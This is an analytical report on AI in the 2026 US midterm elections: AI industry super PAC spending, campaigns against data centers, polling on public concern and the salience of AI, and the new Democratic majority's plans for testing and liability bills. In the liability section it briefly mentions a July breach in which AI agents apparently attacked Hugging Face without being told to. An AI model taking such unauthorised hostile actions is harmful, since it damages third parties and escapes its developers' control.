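Democrats were among the first to receive this money. Before the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions of dollars on Democrats who they thought would regulate lightly, but the groups "lost often", Fortune (2026) reported. Leading the Future backed Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Public First helped Democrats who wanted stronger rules, and spent the most on Bores.

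A politician can take help from AI companies and still favor strict AI laws, because some of the companies want those laws. This makes the donations harder to interpret than an oil company's gifts to opponents of climate policy. They can still do harm, because a member who owes a seat partly to Anthropic's allies might vote for independent testing but hesitate to question Anthropic's executives under oath. The memo that a Jeffries staffer's AI program wrote about Coxon had recommended that kind of caution.

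### The Senate race in Michigan

Mallory McMorrow, who competed for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, published a platform on AI and children's online safety. She wanted to ban cellphones in classrooms and prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, Axios reported.

The chatbot rule would be easy to explain to a parent and fairly easy to write into law. It is also narrow, because a chatbot barred from calling itself a therapist could still give a lonely teenager the same advice. The cellphone ban would apply only during school hours and would not change AI products. Still, McMorrow's platform gave voters concrete proposals on children, as Obama later asked Democrats to do.

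Abdul El-Sayed, a former county health director, was better known for his views on data centers. He supported a moratorium on new ones until federal protections were in place, according to an opinion piece in The Contrarian. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez hold a similar position.

Days before the August primary, Cama (2026) suggested in *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test* that a statewide win by an outspoken critic of data centers could spread the message to other races. El-Sayed won the nomination. Perkins (2026) reported in *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* that opponents of data centers also won primaries for Congress, the state legislature and attorney general.

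El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, was in a weaker position on the issue. *El-Sayed, Rogers face voter opposition to data centers in crucial Senate race* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that 62% of likely Michigan voters in an August poll opposed data center development in the state. Rogers held up to $250,000 in a Blackstone property fund that backs data centers, whereas El-Sayed owned only mutual funds. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with the AI industry, spent just over $1 million to support Rogers.

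El-Sayed won in November, but the race is poor evidence that voters rewarded him for opposing data centers. Mesa (2026) reports in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects* that Israel was at the center of the contest. Two days before the election, Haley Stevens, a House Democrat who had debated El-Sayed during the primary campaign, withdrew her support for him and endorsed Rogers. Democrats had also held the seat since 1979. His victory does show that a candidate could support a moratorium and win a Senate race in a competitive state.

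### "Data Center Darline"

Data centers were more prominent in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham. In her advertisements, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

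The AI industry also spent more to support Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Stan put the support from committees linked to Leading the Future at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, including the groups' spending in her primary runoff. The money may have hurt her as well as helped her, because the accusation that a senator works for data center companies is easier to believe when the AI industry pays for the senator's advertisements.

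Graham is the clearest example of a candidate whose opponents used the issue against her, though nobody can say how many votes she lost because of it. Democrats took Republican Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas on the same night, so she might have lost anyway. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". He said voters objected to data centers because the builders got tax breaks while households paid higher electricity and water bills. Voters with these objections may have no opinion on AI itself.

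In Ohio, Sherrod Brown used the same argument in his campaign to win back a Senate seat. His advertisement said that one of the world's largest data centers was coming to Wood County because his opponent, Jon Husted, had given $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had tried to protect himself by sponsoring a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill did not address past subsidies, and it failed to pass.

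James Talarico, who won in Texas, had a more detailed proposal to end the state's tax breaks for data centers and let communities decide whether to allow the centers. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) linked a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district to anger at noisy, polluting data centers.

Newsweek's evidence for a national pattern is weaker than its headline suggests. The magazine had rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters". That would support a national pattern if far fewer of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, but Newsweek does not say how many were, and its ratings show that Republicans in general favored data centers.

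Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek. AI super PACs on both sides together spent considerably less. Most of what voters heard from Democrats about AI may therefore have been about data centers, which Obama did not mention in the published passages of his remarks.

### What a win record shows

Both super PAC networks had strong records after the Bores race. Of the 28 primary candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won, Jackson had lost and two were still awaiting their elections, according to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only the Bores race.

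Such a record counts how often a group got the result it wanted, which does not show that the group caused it. White has described a strategy of backing winners, in which a super PAC spends fairly small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. The group earns some goodwill from the future member of Congress and adds a win to its record.

Backing favorites can inflate a group's win rate, as it did for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modeled themselves. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the likely or clear favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

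The next table lists the competitive general election races that White had recorded as decided on 4 November and where AI groups had spent money, including in the primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
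| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from a Larsen-funded group for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |
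| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |

Democrats won all eight contests between a Democrat and a Republican. In Nebraska, the Republican beat an independent. The candidates' party explains these results much better than the AI money does. Public First's side won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it had helped one.

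The same caution applies to groups on the other side, because Republicans were losing across the country that year and a group could build a perfect record by opposing vulnerable ones. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers, opposed five candidates, and all five lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six, and all six lost, according to Gage.

### Whether to antagonize the industry

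Before the election, strategists advised Democratic candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups that had more than $300 million to spend. The Financial Times reported the advice, and Wilkins summarized and criticized it in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser and head of policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" on campaigns. He said a candidate had little to gain by risking $20 million of hostile advertising, so often "it is going to be easier to say nothing."

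Bores's experience made this fear reasonable in June. First-time candidates for Congress usually cannot raise close to $8 million to answer such attacks, and few can expect another AI company's allies to help them. The threat alone could also keep candidates quiet about AI. Because no one would then need to spend money against them, campaign finance reports would not show this effect.

In the general election, the fear of AI money looked exaggerated. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI that might take people's jobs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

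Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, gave Democrats the opposite advice in The Contrarian. He wanted the party to campaign against the large technology companies with a few bold proposals that anyone could understand. He thought attacks on data centers were a good start but that stopping there would waste the opportunity. He argued that after the financial crisis, Democrats had helped struggling families but failed to turn public anger at Wall Street into a challenge to its power.

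Fields-Meyer had a point about the need for a public mandate. He recalled that Biden's staff had written AI policy without public demand for it, and Trump easily dismantled their work. But his essay is weaker on policy than on strategy. He offered student debt cancellation and universal health care as models of clear ideas, but referred readers to several research groups for the AI equivalents.

The strategists and Fields-Meyer were also weighing different interests. A campaign manager with one race to win can sensibly avoid a $20 million risk, even if the party as a whole would do better by taking on the industry. Andrews and Brown attacked data centers and won, which gives Fields-Meyer's position some support. But data centers are the least popular part of the industry, and the races do not show how voters would have responded to a campaign for audits of frontier models.

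### A fundraiser with several roles

Party advice on AI may also depend on who has access to the people giving it. In October the investigative site Sludge published *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026), on the work of Helen Milby, treasurer and top paid fundraising adviser of the New Democrat Coalition Action Fund. The fund, which supports the centrist coalition's candidates, paid Milby's firm $462,000 between January 2025 and August 2026, according to the article.

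Milby also runs GlobalWIN, a bipartisan nonprofit that supports women in politics and innovation. Its corporate partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it paid her firm $544,200 for management in 2024. She sits on the advisory board of Kovacevich's Chamber of Progress, which gets some of its funding from OpenAI and Google and says it wants to "shape the kind of Democrats who win in 2026." Milby did not respond to Sludge's request for comment.

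In September, GlobalWIN took congressional staff to the San Francisco area to meet technology companies. At Anthropic, the staff discussed AI policy with its president, Daniela Amodei, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. Jeffries's deputy chief of staff, Emily Noriega-May, was on the trip, and Jeffries called for a slowdown the same month. The organizers had also invited aides to Republican leaders.

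These ties give companies access to staff who help write laws, but they are not evidence that the access changed anyone's position. Congressional staff have good reason to talk to companies that Congress may regulate, and Anthropic was asking for more regulation at the time. The New Democrats had published their main AI policy in July 2025, more than a year before the trip. In it, they reject licensing for AI developers and favor "voluntary collaboration" with them on safety, which is hard to reconcile with Obama's view that voluntary standards would not be enough.

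The coalition's position is important because it had 114 House members before the election, and the Action Fund endorsed 36 of the 46 candidates in the party's program for winning Republican districts. Many of the Democrats elected to replace Republicans would therefore have had help from a group that preferred lighter rules than Obama's statement implied.

### The campaigns after 10 September

The AI campaigns in New York and Michigan came before Obama's call. By the time he spoke, Bores had lost, McMorrow was out of the race, and El-Sayed had won his nomination. Data centers were already a national issue in August, when Trump wrote that communities should reject them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

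More Democrats talked about AI after Obama's remarks, but Colvin said this was because they saw an opening in Trump's position. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which came in the same week as the fundraiser, could also have persuaded candidates to raise the subject.

A stronger case for Obama's influence would need candidates who cited him or adopted something only he had asked for. Repeating his main themes does not show his influence, because Bores and Bronin had used them months earlier. The best-documented Democratic message of the fall, the attack on data centers, owed more to electricity bills and tax breaks than to anything in Obama's published remarks.

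## What surveys and exit polls show about AI and voters

Democrats who campaign on AI oversight are betting that the public is increasingly skeptical of AI and will reward them for it. Whether they are right depends on how worried people are, whether that worry has grown, whether people want government rules, and whether any of this affects their vote. The polls show strong support for rules but a much smaller effect on votes.

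Pollsters distinguish between a voter's opinion on an issue and the issue's salience, which is how much it affects their vote. A voter can tell a pollster that AI needs stricter rules and then choose a candidate entirely because of grocery prices. That voter is part of the majority for AI rules, but a candidate wouldn't win their vote by promising those rules.

### How worried people are

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Just over half (52%) were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

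People were more critical when pollsters asked about the pace of development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In another September poll, by Reuters and the research company Ipsos, more than half of Americans said slowing AI development would be good (*Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, International Business Times, 2026). Jeffries's call for a slowdown that month was therefore in line with public opinion.

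Concern about AI was highest on jobs. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). The 84% is compatible with Pew's 52%, because someone who expects AI both to take jobs and to cure diseases might tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited.

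People also differ in how much they worry about AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in October that 40% of Americans were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 27% were more hopeful than anxious (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mothers were more anxious than hopeful by 46% to 21%, while fathers were more hopeful than anxious by 37% to 29%. Obama's line about children being "corrupted" may therefore appeal more to mothers than to fathers.

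When Navigator asked respondents to choose their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security. That option covered scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the figure combines people who worry about scams with people who share Coxon's fear of extinction.

### Whether the worry has grown

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021, which makes it a better guide to change than a comparison of differently worded polls. Pew Research Center published these results:

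| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT came into wide use, and has hardly changed since. Pew titled the chart "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time", which is true of the whole period but not of the last three years.

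Opinion may still have changed in 2026. The June survey came before the Hugging Face breach and the September warnings from Coxon and Amodei. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times. Pew did find that concern had kept rising among young adults and that more people were worried about losing jobs to AI.

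Answers to another repeated question have swung more widely. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. By July 2025 "good" led by 48% to 28%, but in March 2026 the two were level at 39%. Given the 2023 result, the recent drop looks more like the end of a brief period of optimism than the start of a backlash. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported in March that views of AI were souring, even as more Americans used it.

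Concern about AI grew on some narrower subjects. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a September poll in which Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental effects than a year earlier. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

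"Growing skepticism" is therefore a fair description of some attitudes toward AI but not of overall concern, because most of the public Democrats were addressing had already been uneasy for three years.

### Support for government rules

Reuters and Ipsos polled voters over the six days ending October 5, just after Trump announced his voluntary accord with the industry. Among registered voters, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. The accord had evidently not reassured most voters, because 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all. According to 商傳媒, a third of Republicans agreed.

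Nearly as many voters, 54%, made the same complaint about Congress, and some of them may have blamed both Democrats and Republicans.

Limits on building data centers were less popular than AI rules in general. Overall, 56% of voters supported the limits, including 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans. Republicans are therefore likely to be more receptive to a candidate who proposes AI rules than to one who proposes national limits on data centers.

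Other polls also found majorities for regulation:

- Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support was 74% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 61% among Republicans. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more.
- In a May poll, Fox News found that 40% of registered voters considered federal action on AI rules extremely urgent and 37% considered it very urgent.
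- Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority favored requiring companies' models to meet independent safety benchmarks.

Support for rules was not new either. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 68% of Americans said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% wanted it to protect economic stability. Navigator asked its own question in December 2025 and October 2026, and support rose six points between the two polls.

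The public also did not fully share Trump's priorities. In the late September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so.

All these numbers have the same weakness because respondents can agree that AI needs more rules without giving anything up. People who agree on the general idea might disagree about every bill, as House Democrats did in June.

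Navigator Research asked people to choose the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent picked independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. This suggests that independent testing would win support more easily than Sanders's Department of Artificial Intelligence, though respondents could choose both experts and an agency, and his department would have a board of experts.

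### Which party people trust on AI

Broad support for rules helps Democrats only if voters think Democrats are more likely to deliver them. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better. Democrats led 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. Independents preferred Democrats 54% to 46%.

A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC let people choose neither party and found much less trust in the parties. About four in ten chose neither, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest chose one party or the other. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI. Much of the apparent trust in the Fox poll may therefore have come from people who had little confidence in either party but picked the one they disliked less.

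In the same September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump handled AI. In November, EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved. Different pollsters conducted the two surveys and covered different populations, so the lower number is not evidence that his ratings improved. His unpopularity on AI gave Democrats an opportunity, but many people who disliked his approach had yet to see a better one from Democrats. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that Democrats might "tout" the issue but that she would not believe them until she saw results.

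By the election, Democrats seem to have had a clearer lead on data centers. The advocacy group Climate Power said that a Hart Research exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in contested areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power has an interest in this result. Part of the advantage also probably came from the party's general popularity that year, since voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

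### Why popular rules may win few votes

In Navigator's October survey, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21% included AI when asked to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

Even if all of the 21% who put AI in their top five wanted more rules, another 45% of respondents wanted more rules but left AI out. They make up more than two thirds of the supporters of regulation. By comparison, 61% of respondents chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care.

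The share is much smaller when people can name only one priority instead of five. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 3% of them, or 9,000, care most about data centers. If one in ten of those switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of the issue, the Republican would lose 900 votes and the Democrat would gain 900, changing the margin by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 points. That could decide a very close race but would not change the result in most districts. The real effect could be larger, because an issue that voters rank third or fourth can still affect their vote.

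### What voters said on Election Day

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares this combined 56% with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement.

The Associated Press's separate, much larger AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About one in four called AI data centers "crucial", close to NBC's 23% and well below the shares who said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Voters in both surveys judged each issue separately, so a person could call several crucial.

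The results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Lundry describes an experiment in a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, dated 29 October, that randomly split the sample in half. Pollsters asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and followed up only with people who said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence.

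People asked "how much did this matter?" may say it mattered somewhat, out of politeness or because the question implies that it should. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to welcome a low number. But because respondents were divided at random, the 24-point difference almost certainly came from the wording.

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found the lowest figure for AI's influence on votes after the election. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes its founder, Brent Buchanan, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This matches the pattern in Navigator's survey, but among people who had just voted.

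The table arranges these measures from highest to lowest.

| What the survey measured | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on data centers influenced vote "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot, asked directly | 57% |
| AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | NBC exit poll | 56% |
| Candidates' positions on data centers influenced vote | TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
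| AI data centers "crucial" | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| AI among the top five issues for Washington | Navigator Research | 21% |
| Data centers a priority for Washington in 2027 | TrueDot | 10% |
| Data centers the most important issue in vote | TrueDot | 3% |
| AI the thing that drove vote | Cygnal | 1% |

The results in this table vary so much that people could quote them selectively to argue either that AI decided the election or that nobody cared about it. NBC's comparison between issues is harder to dismiss because voters answered the same kind of question about each one. Even if the wording inflated every number, AI and data centers came well behind prices and corruption.

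These surveys also provide very little evidence about public opinion on the oversight of AI itself. NBC combined AI and data centers in a single answer, and the AP Voter Poll and TrueDot questions were about data centers. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI.

### Whether it was a data center election

Several journalists saw the Democratic victory as a verdict on the AI industry. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped fuel it. Mansoor (2026) went further in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, presenting hatred of data centers as the election's main lesson. PBS News (2026) reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all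 long held by Republicans, had taken hard lines on data centers in their platforms.

The best evidence that voters care about data centers comes from local ballot measures. By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 of them on 3 November, and the side favoring restrictions won 46 and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the city council's rezoning of land for data centers, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

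But in places that vote on data centers, residents are often already fighting one, so these places do not represent the country. The votes are also weak evidence of support for Democrats. In the discussion that Mills reports, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way on the measures. A Republican could vote against a data center and for a Republican member of Congress on the same ballot.

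CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data center in their community but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. The network's exit poll found that 76% of all voters opposed having one, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

CBS also concluded that this opposition benefited Democratic candidates, because most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. But most opponents could have voted for Democrats even if the issue changed no votes. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party regardless of data centers, then at the CBS rates 87 of the Democrats and 62 of the Republicans would oppose a local data center, and 58% of the opponents would vote Democratic. The same problem applies to the finding by CBS News (2026) that opponents of local data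 centers in Ohio voted for Sherrod Brown.

Some evidence from advertising points the other way. Before the election, Democratic and Republican operatives told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were not working well. Afterward, an analysis posted on X found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason still argued that data centers mattered, but suggested that Democrats had less of a contrast to draw because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. Campaigns may also have used these ads mostly in difficult races. Either explanation would make the comparison a poor test of the message.

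The evidence that economic issues mattered most to voters is much more consistent. In the CBS exit polls, people who thought the economy was bad and people whose finances had worsened over two years voted for Democrats for the House (CBS News (2026)). Most voters called inflation a hardship. Inflation was the top issue from 2022 onward in YouGov's tracking polls, which Lundry cites, and on the eve of the election it led jobs and the economy by 19 points and immigration by 23.

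The Democratic coalition was also united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most, according to *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026). A party can win with such a coalition even if no single policy brought its voters together.

But data centers and prices were partly the same issue. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bills. Lundry argues that data centers were a part of the affordability problem that people could see and vote against, whereas they couldn't vote on grocery prices. This explains how data centers could lose 46 local votes even though so few people ranked the subject first.

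Democrats most likely won because voters were unhappy with the economy and with Trump. Data centers probably added to that unhappiness and may have tipped some close races. The evidence that Democrats won by appealing to skepticism about AI is much weaker, and the polls give hardly any reason to think that concern about frontier models decided the election.

### How salience changes

AI's low ranking in 2026 may not last. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for Washington rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue in its surveys rose as much that year, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes.

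Obama spoke during the steepest part of this rise, but Navigator's figures do not show how much of it was due to his remarks rather than other AI news that fall. Some of the increase may also fade if AI gets less attention.

How much an issue matters to voters also depends on what candidates talk about. Voters can hardly base their choice on the independent testing of frontier models if neither candidate in their district mentions it. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic strategist, said at the Mills discussion that the voters he heard from felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. A campaign for AI oversight might have directed that feeling at something specific, but too few candidates made oversight their main message in the general election for the November surveys to test this.

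## What the new Democratic majority plans and what it can pass

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the new members take office on 3 January 2027. Several Democrats have announced plans for AI bills since the election, but the House leadership intends to deal with other subjects first. Trump, who opposes mandatory AI rules, can also veto any bill Congress passes.

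### What comes first

The day after the election, Semafor reported that House Democrats' opening votes would be to repeal cuts to Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), restore lapsed health insurance subsidies, end the war with Iran and phase out Trump's tariffs. Jeffries and his deputies planned to "talk as a caucus" about AI and other issues, according to the extract in Political Wire's *House Democrats Debate Their Agenda* (2026).

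Freking (2026), in *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*, reported the same sequence three days later. Jeffries said bills to lower costs in areas such as housing, energy, groceries and caregiving would follow those votes. Five working groups were preparing the bills. Ted Lieu said Democrats would get to AI and data centers at some point. He promised public hearings and "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers". He was also helping to write a document of priorities for Jeffries to consider.

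Health care is a practical place to start because Democrats can vote in their first week on a measure very similar to one the House has already passed. That measure, which would have extended the insurance subsidies, passed the House in the outgoing Congress with some Republican votes but stalled in the Senate. Democrats still have no agreed text on AI, because Lieu's commission promised its framework only for the end of the year.

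Jeffries became more specific on 25 November in an interview with MeidasTouch, a progressive media company. MeidasTouch Network (2026) published a list of 15 goals that he accepted for "the first 100 days to one year", including a higher minimum wage, a ban on stock trading by members of Congress and changes to the Supreme Court. AI is not on the list. The closest item is ending *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that led to super PACs, through which AI investors and executives spent heavily in 2026.

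The list came from the host, Ben Meiselas. The transcript in *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES ON MEIDAS TOUCH* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2026) begins with him reading out bills and asking Jeffries for a yes or no on each. The omission of AI may therefore reflect what Meiselas thought his audience cared about. But Jeffries's own office also left out AI when it summarized the interview as a commitment to lower the cost of living and hold "the crooks in the Trump administration accountable".

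A broader list, Black Power War Room's *The Jeffries Agenda*, has 20 commitments that the advocacy group found in Jeffries's speech in Denver on 13 November and in his other public statements. None is to pass an AI law, but one is to investigate what the group calls a national security scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with subpoenas if needed. Jim Himes and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees, are to lead the investigation.

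These lists fit poorly with a public radio headline of 16 November, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Both accounts can be right, because committee chairs can work on AI while the Speaker gives the early votes to health care. Still, Jeffries and 107 of his members had wanted action on AI before the September recess. They will control the calendar in January, but by early December Jeffries had not named a date for a vote on any AI bill.

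### Testing and liability

Every bill that has not become law, including the FRONTIER Act and Sanders's two proposals, expires with the current Congress on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The table lists the main AI proposals that Democrats have announced or renewed since the election, as well as a senator's plan for a new committee.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do | Status in early December |
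|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent experts evaluate leading AI models against safety standards | Planned for 2027 |
| Liability | Rep. Lori Trahan | Make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers | Draft released on 7 October |
| Electricity costs | Sen. Chuck Schumer | Protect consumers from higher bills linked to data centers | Stated priority |
| Single data center bill | Rep. Greg Landsman | Combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy | Planned for 2027 |
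| AI agency | Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed | An independent regulator polices AI companies | Campaign proposal |
| Select committee | A senator | Give AI its own committee in the Senate | Under discussion |

Trahan's plans are the most relevant to frontier models. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, described two bills to Reuters (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, in Claims Journal, 2026). One would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards.

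This sounds like the audits in her June draft but could go further. Those auditors would have checked whether a company complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. A tester examines the model itself, which could fail even if the company had followed its framework completely.

The article does not specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a model that failed, and those details matter more than the word "independent". In the new bill, Trahan could keep the FRONTIER Act's power to halt deployment. She will also have to decide whether to offer Republicans preemption again, now that Democrats control the committees that would write the law.

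Trahan's other bill, a draft called the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party is someone outside the dealings between a company and its customer.

Hugging Face was in roughly this position after the July breach. The victim of such an intrusion would usually have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could answer that nobody told the models to attack anyone or could have foreseen that they would. A law that made developers clearly responsible for their agents' actions would weaken that defense.

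Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, suggested that liability might be a particularly effective way to restrain the AI industry. With liability, Congress need not predict every danger in advance. But a court cannot collect more than a company has. Amodei had warned of damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Liability for that much would bankrupt many developers, and a company that expects bankruptcy has little reason to care whether it owes $100 billion or $500 billion. Testing is a better protection against disasters on that scale, so it makes sense for Trahan to pursue both testing and liability.

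Senators had begun work on similar ideas before the election. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell would normally be in line to chair the committee in January.

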